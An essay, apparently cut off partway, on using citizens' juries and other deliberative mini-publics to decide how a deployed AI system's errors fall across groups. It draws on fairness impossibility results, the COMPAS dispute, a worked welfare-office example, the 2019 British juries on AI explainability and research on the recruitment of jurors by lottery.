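# Citizens' juries and other deliberative mini-publics as a way to set acceptable bias trade-offs in deployed AI systems

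## The fairness choice in a deployed system, and what a citizens' jury is

A deliberative mini-public is a small group of people, chosen by lottery to reflect a population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and give a judgement. A citizens' jury is a small mini-public, usually of about 12 to 30 people, that hears witnesses over several days and then answers a set question. Public authorities have mostly used such juries for issues such as hospitals, roads, town planning and the environment. A newer proposal is for a jury to decide how an AI system's errors should be distributed among the people it classifies.

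Agencies and companies use AI systems to rank defendants by their risk of reoffending, patients by their chance of illness, or benefit claims by the likelihood that something is wrong with them, as Amsterdam's welfare algorithm did. Every such system makes errors. When the outcome a system predicts is more common in one group than in another, the usual definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once, so someone has to decide which errors fall on whom.

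### From a score to four outcomes

A welfare office might use software that gives each claim a risk score, an estimate of how likely the claim is to be faulty. The office picks a threshold, and an investigator looks into every claim that scores above it. The system can wrongly flag a sound claim (a false positive, or wrongful flag) or pass over a faulty one (a false negative, or missed case). A lower threshold catches more faulty claims but puts more honest people under investigation, and a higher one does the reverse. So the office is already weighing harm to some people against harm to others when it picks a threshold, before it compares any groups.

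To compare groups, analysts turn these counts into rates, and much of the disagreement comes from what they divide by. The false positive rate is the share of people flagged among those who should not have been. The false discovery rate is the share of all flags that are wrong. The false positive share is the number of wrongful flags divided by the number of people in the group. Statistical parity means that the system flags each group at the same rate, whether or not the flags are correct.

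The base rate also matters. It is the share of a group that truly has the property the system tries to detect, and the office has no direct control over it.

### One system, two groups

Suppose the office handles claims from two groups of 1,000 people. There are 400 faulty claims in group A and 200 in group B. The system appears to treat the groups equally, because in each group it finds 75% of the faulty claims and 40% of its flags are wrong.

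| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims | 400 | 200 |
| Faulty claims found | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongful flags | 200 | 100 |
| Sound claims | 600 | 800 |
| False discovery rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 12.5% |
| False positive share | 20% | 10% |
| Share of group flagged | 50% | 25% |

An honest claimant in A runs a one in three risk of investigation, and an honest claimant in B a one in eight risk. Nobody programmed that gap. It follows from an identity that links the four quantities within any group:

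false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [false discovery rate / (1 − false discovery rate)] × share of cases found

The base rate times the share of cases found gives the correct flags as a fraction of the group. If 40% of flags are wrong, there are 0.4/0.6 wrongful flags for each correct one. Dividing the wrongful flags by the people who are not cases gives the false positive rate, which is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 33.3%, for A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%, for B. When the last two factors are equal across groups, any difference in false positive rates comes from the first factor, which depends only on the base rate.

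Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out this relation and drew the general conclusion. If base rates differ and a flag is equally reliable in both groups, the system cannot also have equal false positive rates and equal rates of missed cases. (The formula leaves one way out, a system that never flags anybody wrongly.)

Suppose the office wants honest people in A to face the same 12.5% risk of being flagged as honest people in B. To keep flags equally reliable in both groups, it could find only 28% of A's faulty claims instead of 75%, and would miss about 288 of the 400. It could not raise B's risk to A's level and keep flags equally reliable, because it would have to find twice as many faulty claims in B as exist. Alternatively, it can let the reliability of flags differ. With a false positive rate of 20% and three-quarters of faulty claims found in both groups,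 120 of 420 flags in A would be wrong (29%), and 160 of 310 in B (52%). The office would also investigate 60 more honest people in B than it does now. Chouldechova thinks unequal reliability may be better, at least in some cases, because the alternatives tend to relieve some people in a group by burdening others in it.

The remaining measures also conflict. If both groups had a false positive rate of 12.5%, the system would wrongly flag 75 per 1,000 people in A and 100 in B, so B would now be worse off by the false positive share. A system that made no mistakes would violate statistical parity, because it would flag 400 people in A and 200 in B.

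The best-known real dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Northpointe, the vendor, answered that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova checked both claims against the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found them correct. Because 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were recorded as reoffending, a tool whose labels were equally reliable for both groups had to show some imbalance in its error rates. Lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white level while keeping the labels equally reliable would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend.

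Those base rates may be unreliable, as Chouldechova points out, because the data record only who was caught. American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, according to FBI figures. If they catch offenders from one group more readily, every rate calculated from the records will be skewed. A welfare office has the same problem, since it knows only about the faulty claims that someone investigated.

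Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that in each group, about 30% of people with a score of 30%, for example, are true cases. The second is that people who are not cases get the same average score in both groups. The third is that people who are cases also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly.

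The core of the proof is an equation for the average score in a group. Calibration makes that average equal to the group's base rate, p. Let x be the average score of people who are not cases and y the average score of people who are. Then (1 − p)x + py = p. If x and y are the same in two groups with different base rates, the equation must hold for both values of p. That is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it would still apply if a panel of caseworkers replaced the software.

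### Why arithmetic cannot choose, and who does

The theorems show which combinations of fairness criteria are impossible, but they do not rank the remaining options. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. Which measure matters most to people depends largely on how the system affects them. An honest claimant will care about the false positive rate, which is their risk of being wrongly flagged. An investigator opening a file wants to know what share of flags are wrong. Residents of a district that investigators visit every week may care about the number of visits.

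The office could have the computer minimise the total cost of its errors, but only after somebody has set a cost for each kind. For risk tools in criminal justice, Chouldechova cites estimates that a missed reoffender costs from 2.6 to upwards of 15 times as much as a wrongful high-risk label. The ends of that range would justify very different thresholds, and no dataset shows how much weight an innocent person's ordeal should get. Law can rule out some options, for instance where it requires employers or colleges to hire or admit groups in equal proportion, but it seldom specifies which rate a welfare office should equalise.

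Economists have a better objection to equalising rates for their own sake, which is that requiring parity between groups can leave every group worse off. *Bridging Machine Learning and Mechanism Design towards Algorithmic Fairness* (Finocchiaro, Maio and colleagues, 2021) reviews work showing this. That is a good reason to examine the consequences of a measure before choosing it, but it doesn't settle who should examine them. On that question, the paper cites the view that a fairness measure should fit its context and be developed with stakeholders.

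By default, the people closest to the system make the fairness choice. A developer decides what the software optimises, a vendor chooses which statistic to use in defending the product, and an official sets the threshold, perhaps according to how many investigators are available. Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of ‘Fairer’ Algorithms*, describe the development of such systems as concentrated among a few people, with far-reaching consequences. They offer this as background and did not set out to measure it, but the COMPAS case fits their description. The vendor had its own fairness criterion, and the public argument began only after journalists applied a different one.

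Webb and colleagues gave 106 postgraduates and working professionals five algorithms for allocating scarce places on university courses and asked which they preferred. Fewer than five comments showed a possible misunderstanding, which is encouraging for lay participation, although only about a fifth of the participants came from non-technical backgrounds. More than three-quarters of their choices went to algorithms that guaranteed every student a minimum level of satisfaction, but participants disagreed about whether good grades should earn priority, and many changed their minds when the places were in medical specialisms instead of electives. Discussion in the focus groups brought out their reasons but did not bring them closer to agreement. An office that had to set a threshold would have learned a lot from these results but would still need a way to decide. A citizens' jury gives participants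 testimony and time to consider it, and requires them to reach an answer.

### Where the citizens' jury comes from

Ned Crosby, an American political scientist, devised the citizens' jury in 1971 while writing a doctoral dissertation on social ethics. According to the Jefferson Center's *Our History*, the aim was for citizens to use more reason and empathy when discussing a policy or evaluating candidates. Crosby founded the center in 1974 and tested the method until 1983, alone or with a small part-time staff. The method spread later, and the center ran 22 juries in the 1990s.

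Peter Dienel, a German, invented the planning cell slightly before the citizens' jury appeared. *USA* (Crosby, 2005) dates it to 1969 or 1970 and calls it "remarkably similar". Dienel had worked on the planning staff of a state chancellery and concluded that leading politicians loved problems they could solve quickly. *Die Planungszelle* (Dienel, 2002) recalls that the early plans would have released citizens from work for three months. That was cut to four weeks, then three, and eventually four days proved enough. Each cell has about 25 paid members, and several cells work through the same programme. A consumer protection project in spring 2002 ran 18 cells with 450 people, at 130 euros a head.

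The planning cell's administrative details are meant to guard against self-interest. Members serve for only four days, so they have no promotion or re-election to seek. An independent body has to run the process, because a citizens' report that the city administration wrote for itself would be worthless. Dienel makes *Betroffenheit*, the condition of being affected, the key idea of the model, yet affected parties serve as informants while randomly selected laypeople write the report. If the same model were used for a welfare algorithm, a claimant whom the system wrongly flagged could testify, but would help write the report only if randomly selected.

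Several other bodies resemble a citizens' jury. The averages below come from Česnulaitytė's chapter, *Models of representative deliberative processes*, in a 2020 OECD report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collected 289 cases for the report.

| Form | People | Days of meetings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | Collective recommendations |
| Planning cell | 24 | 3.2 | Citizens' report |
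| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | Detailed recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | Opinions and how they changed |

A citizens' assembly is larger than a jury and typically takes most of a year. Governments have used assemblies mainly for constitutional and institutional questions. A deliberative poll surveys people before and after they hear experts and talk in groups, and reports how their views changed without asking them to agree on an answer. In a focus group like those that Webb and colleagues ran, researchers collect participants' views, but participants do not hear competing witnesses or have to reach a verdict. Members of a stakeholder council are chosen because they belong to an interested group or speak for one. A council can therefore guarantee that affected people are present, which a lottery cannot, but it cannot claim to be representative of the wider population.

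The names are used inconsistently. Česnulaitytė reclassified five British and Canadian "citizens' assemblies" as juries, and suggests that British organisers avoided the word "jury" because earlier juries had left a poor impression. Juries in Australia and Canada usually have 36 to 45 members, which raises the average in the table. The Jefferson Center's *Components of a Citizens Jury* recommends 15 to 24, few enough that quiet jurors can still be heard. According to Česnulaitytė's *Key trends*, another chapter of the OECD report, the jury under its various names was the most common model up to October 2019, with 115 uses, or 41% of all cases. A jury cost about 67,000 euros on average.

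### The steps of a jury

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries on AI, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each jury had 18 members and lasted five days.

1. A commissioning body, meaning the agency, company or research team that convenes the jury and receives its verdict, settles the question, or "charge". The British juries had to say whether AI systems should explain their decisions even at some cost in accuracy.
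2. An organiser at arm's length takes over the running, and an oversight panel checks the plans for slant. In Britain a social enterprise ran the juries, and three outsiders reviewed every scenario, witness brief and questionnaire.
3. The organiser recruits jurors. The textbook method is sortition, or selection by lottery, in practice usually a lottery among volunteers with quotas, which fix the minimum and maximum number of seats for people with a given characteristic. The British organisers advertised, mainly on a job website, and picked 36 of 451 applicants to match the census and the spread of public opinion on automated decisions. Each juror received £500, plus £25 for expenses.
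4. The organiser selects witnesses and prepares briefing material. Some witnesses give a neutral account, while others argue for a side.
5. Jurors hear the witnesses and question them. The Jefferson Center requires presenters to keep ample time free for short, direct answers.
6. Jurors discuss the matter in small groups and together, with moderators who try to stop anyone from dominating. In Manchester and Coventry they worked through four scenarios, two medical and two from recruitment and criminal justice, and listed on flip charts what spoke for and against three possible systems.
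7. The jury decides, by a vote, by recommendations in its own words, or both. The British jurors voted anonymously and could each type in up to three reasons.
8. The commissioning body responds. The EPA's *Public Participation Guide*, from the American environmental regulator, expects the sponsor to follow the recommendations or explain why not.

The order of the steps varies. The Government of South Australia's checklist puts the charge after the selection of jurors, whereas the British organisers began with the questions and worked out from them what jurors would need to know. After a jury on a running AI system, somebody also has to turn the verdict into a threshold or another software setting, a step that a jury on a hospital site does not need.

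### Three tests of legitimacy

A jury can go wrong at any of these steps, and political scientists sort the failures with a scheme that Caluwaerts and Reuchamps (2015) take from earlier work by Victor Bekkers and Arthur Edwards. Input legitimacy concerns who takes part and whose needs and opinions are heard. Throughput legitimacy concerns how the process runs, from the choice of evidence to the conduct of the discussion. Output legitimacy concerns what effects the result has.

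For the welfare office, the input test would be whether anyone from group A sat on the jury and whether claimants had any say in the question put to it. The throughput test would be whether the jurors heard from someone who had been wrongly investigated, and whether the less confident jurors spoke. The output test would be whether the software shows that the office moved the threshold and that the new setting did what the jurors intended.

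The same division helps in looking for manipulation. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics*, a 2025 article, examines the three phases of the permanent citizens' dialogue in German-speaking Belgium for points where powerful people could manipulate it, and finds that its complex procedures leave considerable leeway. A good result on one test does not make up for a bad one on another. An agency could draw a faultless sample of the public, let it deliberate for a week and then ignore its report. It could also follow exactly the verdict of a panel that had never met anyone the system flagged.

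## Turning a fairness trade-off into a question jurors can answer

People who have never worked with the software cannot tell whether a threshold of 0.62 is fair, but they can judge whether one honest claimant in three should have to go through an investigation, once they know what that involves. Turning the threshold into a question they can answer takes a good deal of work before the jury meets. Developers list the settings the system can reach, and analysts work out how each one would affect people in each group. Caseworkers and claimants describe what those outcomes are like. The jurors then say which setting they would accept.

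### A menu for the welfare office

The hypothetical welfare office again has 1,000 claimants in each of two groups, with 400 faulty claims in group A and 200 in group B. Option 1 keeps the office's current setting, which makes flags equally reliable in both groups. Option 2 would raise the threshold for A and lower it for B until honest claimants in both groups had the same 20% risk of being wrongly flagged.

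| | Option 1: flags equally reliable | Option 2: equal risk for honest people |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims found | 450 (A 300, B 150) | 390 (A 220, B 170) |
| Faulty claims missed | 150 (A 100, B 50) | 210 (A 180, B 30) |
| Wrongful flags | 300 (A 200, B 100) | 280 (A 120, B 160) |
| An honest person's risk of a flag | A 1 in 3, B 1 in 8 | 1 in 5 in both |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 40% in both | A 35%, B 48% |
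| Investigations | 750 | 670 |

Changing from Option 1 to Option 2 would spare 80 honest people in A an investigation and put 60 more honest people in B through one. The office would find 80 fewer faulty claims in A and 20 more in B, or 60 fewer overall. Honest claimants in A would benefit, while honest claimants in B and whoever pays for the additional undetected faulty claims would be worse off.

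The menu should include only options that the office can carry out. With its present software, the office cannot cut wrongful flags in A to 120 and still find 300 faulty claims there, because a higher threshold removes correct flags along with wrong ones. It would need a better model to do both. Before the jury meets, a lawyer also has to check whether the office may legally apply different thresholds to different groups.

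The remaining choice depends on values, and jurors can disagree about it without making a mistake that a statistician could correct. Option 2 saves 20 honest people from investigation but misses 60 more faulty claims, so a juror who cares only about the totals would prefer it only if they thought a wrongful investigation was more than three times as bad as a missed faulty claim. Another juror may give little weight to totals and hold that honest people should run the same risk whichever group they belong to. A third may object that Option 2 shifts the burden onto honest people in B, where nearly half of all flags would be wrong.

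The organisers can influence the jurors' answer by what they show them. If they gave only overall accuracy, jurors would compare 77.5% with 75.5% and probably pick Option 1, without learning that the choice moves investigations from one group to the other. Option 2 also involves 80 fewer investigations, so part of the fall in cases found comes from looking at fewer claims, and jurors would want to know how the office plans to use the spare staff time.

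It is less clear how much of the statistics jurors should see. Researchers often show people the results of two or three models and infer from their choice which fairness metric they favour. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, object that this saves people effort but hides the metric, so the inference may be wrong. They built an interactive tool that explained eight metrics directly to 18 people with no background in AI. Eight found it mentally taxing, and six called for a clearer explanation of what the metrics mean in practice. A jury has days for the task instead of an hour or two. Its organisers could start with what happens to people and name the rates later, when jurors have a reason to learn them.

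A question can be easy to understand and still build in assumptions. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States about automated decisions and described bias as a preference for brunettes. In the hiring scenario, the four possible answers ranged from a system that strongly favours brunettes but is otherwise correct to one that does not favour them but gives a "highly incorrect" chance of being hired. Every reduction in bias came with a loss of accuracy, and after a pilot the researchers removed the neutral answer so that people would have to choose. Brunettes also have no history of exclusion from jobs, so people might answer differently about a group that has one.

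### The Manchester and Coventry juries

The two British juries of 2019 chose from a menu of AI systems, and their votes are the best evidence so far of how jurors make such a choice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre in Manchester jointly commissioned the juries. The government had asked the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, to write guidance on explaining AI decisions, and the ICO wanted to know what an informed public would expect.

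On the first two of the five days, one witness introduced the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, a lawyer covered data protection, and two more witnesses argued for accuracy and for explanation. Jurors spent the third and fourth days on the four scenarios and the fifth on general questions. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), every scenario offered the same three hypothetical systems:

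- System A was 75% accurate and gave a full explanation.
- System B was 85% accurate and gave a partial explanation, meaning that people would know which factors mattered but not how.
- System C was 95% accurate and gave no explanation.

The jurors had to say which system the organisation in each scenario should choose. Van der Veer and colleagues report the combined votes of all 36 jurors.

| Scenario | System A | System B | System C |
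|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors gave different reasons in different settings. They thought a patient offered a kidney mainly needs to know that there is a match, and that a poor match wastes an organ someone else could have used. In recruitment, they put less weight on accuracy because they doubted that a vacancy has one best candidate, and they thought a rejected applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. They argued most passionately about criminal justice. Some doubted that software could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all, and many wanted offenders to know which factors they could work on. No juror concluded that AI decisions need an explanation in every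 context.

The jurors also answered a simpler question about how important it is for the person concerned to get an explanation. In the kidney case, 13 of 36 called it very or fairly important, yet only three voted for a system that would provide one. Most people will say yes to an explanation if they don't have to give anything up for it. An office that asked claimants whether they favour equal treatment would have the same problem, which is a good argument for stating what people would give up under each option.

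The results have several weaknesses as a guide to what the public would choose. The jurors had all answered an advertisement. The Jefferson Center, which facilitated the juries, calls the recruitment "random selection" on its project page, but the same page mentions radio, newspaper and job advertisements. A third of the jurors had a university degree, compared with 27% of the population, and 61% had work, compared with 76%.

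The organisers invented the accuracy figures to give jurors clear and consistent choices. The ICO acknowledges the criticism that the choice was a "false dichotomy", since it is often possible, though harder, to explain a highly accurate system. It replies that jurors needed a clear choice and that accurate but opaque systems might become common. That is reasonable for a study of how people weigh accuracy against explainability. It would be inadequate for a jury whose verdict an agency planned to build into software, because the agency might be unable to deliver the chosen option, or might have been able to offer a better one.

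The ICO also acknowledged that its wording may have led jurors to look at the three systems from the standpoint of the majority, for whom the decision is accurate. When it later showed the results to people from industry and government, some of them doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined getting a wrong diagnosis. A jury on the welfare system would need wording that emphasises the people the system gets wrong, because almost everything in dispute concerns them.

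The British jurors also did not have to choose between groups. System C would be wrong about five people in a hundred, but the menu did not specify who those five were. Some jurors raised this point unprompted. One wrote that the data behind kidney matching would favour people who were already well, and jurors noted that patients have to be fit enough to receive a transplant, so there is little information on how sicker patients would fare. But their votes do not show how they would have divided errors between two groups if asked.

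The two juries also disagreed about recruitment. Fourteen of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose System B, while Manchester split evenly, with six votes for each system. Both juries heard the same presentations and had the same facilitators. With only 18 people on each jury, chance may account for much of the gap, but a company that had commissioned only the Coventry jury would have received a clear mandate that the Manchester jury would not have given it.

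Even the contrast between medicine and the other two fields is uncertain, because jurors heard from different kinds of witnesses. For the medical scenarios, they watched interviews with a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. For recruitment and criminal justice, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, but not from rejected applicants or people who had been arrested. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this difference may have affected the votes.

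### Asking for a metric or a tolerance

No citizens' jury appears to have published a verdict on which fairness metric a deployed system must meet, or on how large a gap between groups is tolerable, though one may well exist in a local authority's files or a little-read report. Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier work and knew of no study in which the people concerned had negotiated the choice of a metric. Their own experiment with the 18 participants comes fairly close to what such a jury would do.

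The researchers used social media and university channels to recruit people aged 18 to 47 whom AI decisions could affect. Participants worked with a model that rated loan applicants as good or bad credit risks. In a one-hour individual session, each ranked their three preferred fairness metrics and set a tolerance, the largest gap they would still call fair. Seven put conditional statistical parity first. A model meets this standard if it gives good ratings equally often to both groups among people who are alike in relevant respects, such as savings or employment. Others preferred to compare individuals, for example by asking whether a woman's rating would change if the record said she was a man. Nobody put plain statistical parity first, although researchers use it more than any other metric.

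The tolerances for a gap between two groups ranged from 0% to 30% and averaged about 9%. No two participants gave the same answers for all the kinds of fairness they considered. Most accepted some unfairness because they thought perfect fairness was impossible.

The participants then met in three teams to agree on a metric. In one team, each member presented their preferences, nobody changed their mind, and a vote failed because the team would accept only a unanimous result. All three teams eventually settled on a combination. Two would compare groups first and use a test of individual treatment as a backup, and the third reversed the order. One participant suggested applying the individual test when somebody complains, which would give a welfare office a usable general setting and a route of appeal. But a combination can also put off the decision. Developers would still need to know what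 to do when the two metrics conflict, and the teams did not have to agree on a tolerance.

More information may not lead people to agree. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found that people care about fairness in algorithms but disagree about what it requires. Telling them explicitly that a decision's setting was unfair had no effect on their opinion of algorithms designed to make up for past discrimination. Several days of discussion might have more effect than such a statement, but a commissioning body would be unwise to count on consensus.

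Jurors can discuss a tolerance more easily when they can see its consequences. In the welfare example, the false positive rates of the two groups differ by about 21 percentage points under Option 1 and not at all under Option 2. If the office applied each option to a random half of the claims, the gap would be about 10 points. The office would find 420 faulty claims and wrongly flag 290 people, 160 in A and 130 in B. A threshold between the two options would do about as well without the randomness. Jurors who had accepted a 10-point gap in the abstract could use these figures to decide whether they still accept it.

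### When the trade-off is real

Offering jurors a menu of options assumes that the office cannot do better than those options. In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) argues that people accept this assumption far too easily, because two measurements of a model can conflict even when the values they stand for do not. Fazelpour is objecting to the usual view, in which engineers work out what is technically possible, the public or its representatives decide which value comes first, and the choice of model follows.

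The formal part of the argument is short. Let H be the set of all models that a developer could train, and let C be those among them that meet some fairness condition. Every model in C is also in H, so

lowest prediction error in C ≥ lowest prediction error in H

A fairness condition can therefore never reduce the lowest possible error, but it can leave it unchanged. Developers can often train many models that predict about as well as the best one, and these may treat groups quite differently. If one of them meets the condition, developers can use it with almost no loss of accuracy. Meeting the condition significantly reduces accuracy only when none of these models qualifies, and developers cannot know that until they have looked.

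In some public programmes the loss is tiny. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four:

- mental health outreach to people at risk of going to jail in Johnson County, Kansas
- housing inspections in San Jose, California
- support for pupils likely to drop out of school in El Salvador
- help for American teachers' crowdfunding requests (this one was hypothetical, using public data)

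Each programme could help only a fixed number of cases, such as 500 people in Johnson County over four months. The researchers measured fairness by recall, the share of people in need whom the programme reaches. Their unadjusted models had large disparities. In Johnson County, recall was about 50% higher for white people than for others, and the gap in El Salvador was larger. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise recall without changing the number of cases selected. This reduced the disparities substantially and changed the share of places that went to people in need by at most one percentage point in each of the four programmes.

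This is strong evidence against assuming that fairness requires a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't settle the welfare office's choice. Option 1 already has equal recall, since the office finds 75% of the faulty claims in each group, yet an honest person in A is still far more likely to be investigated. Rodolfa and colleagues chose recall because their programmes offer help, so the main injustice is being overlooked. They say that punitive uses raise more concern about false positives. The two options also differ in which kind of fairness they satisfy, and when base rates differ, no imperfect model can satisfy every kind.

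Equal recall on a list of fixed length also means that some people lose a place to others. An average can hide this. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) assigned unemployed people to support programmes with and without fairness constraints. The constraints barely reduced average employment chances, but some types of unemployed people gained and others lost, mainly among those whose position in the labour market was already weak. Jurors who heard only about the small average effect would not know that there was a trade-off to decide.

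Sometimes an agency can improve both accuracy and fairness. In *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026) examined American property tax, which local assessors base on estimates of each home's value. Owners of cheap homes tend to pay too much, because assessors with little data put most values too close to the average. The researchers built their own valuation models using 26 million sales from 95% of counties, and gave the models more information about the properties. This made the estimates more accurate in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness went together more than 99% of the time. In hundreds of counties, free census data alone would significantly improve both.

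Many property tax assessors are far from the limit of what their data allow, so they don't have to give up accuracy for fairness, and a jury that helped them choose between the two would be wasting its time. Property tax differs from welfare investigations, though. Assessors estimate a price, and Smith and colleagues measured fairness by whether owners of cheaper homes pay a larger share of their home's value in tax, so the theorems about error rates in groups with different base rates do not directly apply. Smith and colleagues also leave open whether a trade-off would appear once assessors had made all the easy improvements. Before it convenes a jury, the welfare office should at least have someone outside the development team test whether better data would improve on both options.

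### Who writes the menu, and what they leave out

In practice, developers would probably write the jurors' question. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people who worked on algorithms in the Dutch public sector, ten of them in social security. Developers were the most prominent in most tasks and at most stages. They sometimes also acted as advisers, for example in deciding which characteristics should be used to predict fraud, without the expertise or guidance this required. Policymakers and the staff who used the systems often could not interpret the systems' limitations and relied on the developers. Citizens had no input at any stage. Eleven interviews with insiders are a small basis for generalising, but a jury convened in such an organisation would come too late to influence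 most of the choices that matter to claimants, unless someone reopened them.

An independent review of the materials is only a partial remedy. The oversight panel for the British juries looked for bias towards accuracy or towards explanation, so it checked whether the organisers had presented the chosen options fairly. A panel for the welfare office would also need to ask whether any options were missing.

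One of these is a different prediction target. Fazelpour cites a well-known case from American healthcare, in which developers used the cost of a patient's past care as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Cost was an especially poor guide to need for black patients, partly because of existing injustices. A jury that weighed accuracy against fairness in that system would have been considering how accurately it predicted cost rather than need. With a better measure of need, the system could have become both fairer and more accurate in the sense that doctors care about.

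The welfare office may have a similar problem with the word "faulty", which covers anything from a large concealed income to a box ticked by mistake. Suppose that 250 of the faulty claims in A and 50 of those in B contain only small clerical errors. If the office looked only for serious faults, there would be 150 in each group. With equal base rates, the theorems would no longer force it to choose between equally reliable flags and equal false positive rates. The real figures might be very different, so the office should check its old case files before asking 20 people to spend a week on a dilemma that its own definition may have created.

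Organisers also tend to treat staffing as fixed. In the projects that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, the budget determined the length of each list. San Jose has 4,500 properties with several homes each and too few inspectors to visit them all every year. A city council could change such a limit, although a developer has to accept it.

More caseworkers would also change what happens after a flag. Suppose the welfare office hired enough of them to read each flagged file before opening an investigation, and they dismissed half of the wrongful flags and none of the correct ones. Under Option 1, the office would still find all 450 faulty claims, but it would investigate 150 honest people instead of 300. The risk for an honest person in A would fall from one in three to one in six, which is lower than under Option 2. An honest person in B would still face a much lower risk, one in 16, so the question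 of equality would remain. But many jurors might prefer this to either option if they knew what it cost.

The example also illustrates Fazelpour's point that people usually make the final decision with the software's help, so the result can be more or less fair than the model. Caseworkers might equally make the result less fair by dismissing flags more readily in one group than in the other, so the office would have to measure what they do. Some harms also appear too late to show in the current year's approval figures. For example, a bank that approves more loans for a disadvantaged group may leave some borrowers with debts they cannot repay and a worse credit record than before.

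Jurors' options should also include not using the system at all. None of the British jurors' three choices left the decision to a person. The survey by Bosri and colleagues suggests that many people would want that choice. Each participant rated how acceptable they found human and automated decisions in one of four scenarios (medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages). In three of the four, participants significantly preferred human decisions. They valued people's ability to understand context and consider things that are hard to quantify, but they also worried about human bias. The survey took about 15 minutes and its participants were paid online volunteers, so it shows initial views that might change once jurors hear evidence.

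The evidence would have to include how well the alternative works. If the welfare office dropped the software and picked 750 claims at random, it would find about 225 faulty ones and investigate about 525 honest people. Everyone in both groups would run the same 37.5% risk of investigation, but honest people in both A and B would be worse off than under the current system. Experienced caseworkers would presumably do better than chance, but to find out by how much, the office would have to have them sort a sample of old claims without seeing the scores. Knowing this, jurors might still reject the software, perhaps because they think nobody should be investigated for statistically resembling other people.

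A commissioning body that has already signed the contract may be unwilling to hear this. If so, it should tell jurors on the first morning that they can only adjust the system, so that nobody later presents their verdict as consent to using it. If it is willing, holding the jury over two weekends instead of five days in a row lets jurors ask for a new option on the first Sunday and gives analysts the week to work out whom it would help and hurt.

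## Random selection and the chance that affected people are in the room

Once the welfare office has its options, somebody has to select the 20 or so people who will choose among them. The organisers of the British AI juries selected from people who had answered an advertisement. Many larger mini-publics use a two-stage lottery, which makes it harder for an agency to pick favourites and usually produces a panel that resembles the population in age, sex and education. The lottery is much less likely to seat somebody whom the software has wrongly flagged than to achieve that resemblance.

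### Invitations, volunteers and a draw

The organiser first sends invitations to thousands of randomly chosen people or households. Those willing to serve reply with details such as their age, sex and education, and they form the pool. A computer program then draws the panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas, such as between 19 and 21 women on a panel of 40.

Few people accept an invitation to join a mini-public. For Climate Assembly UK, a national assembly of 110 people in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible members. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) report in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* that 1,715 of them, or 2.9%, volunteered. That is fairly normal. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found a median acceptance rate of 4% among the 343 cases with usable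 figures in an OECD database, and an Australian citizens' jury had a rate of only 1.8%. Some rates are much higher, such as 17.5% in Bologna and 44% in Georgia, but organisers count acceptances in different ways, and the British assembly on Brexit in 2017 could have reported either 55% or 23%.

People who accept an invitation differ from those who don't. Flanigan and colleagues estimated that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely than others to volunteer for the climate assembly. The pool of volunteers also had too few people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change. They should have had six or seven of the 110 seats, but only four of them were in the pool, so no method of drawing the panel could have given them their share.

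### Why equal chances and a representative panel conflict

If everybody accepted, a simple draw would give each resident the same chance of a seat, and the panel would mirror the population on average. When the panel is drawn from volunteers, the organiser usually has to give up either equal chances or a representative panel. *Fair Sortition Made Transparent* (Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia) gives an example in which half the panel must be women but three-quarters of the volunteers are men. With 100 volunteers for 20 seats, women would have on average a 40% chance of a seat and men 13%.

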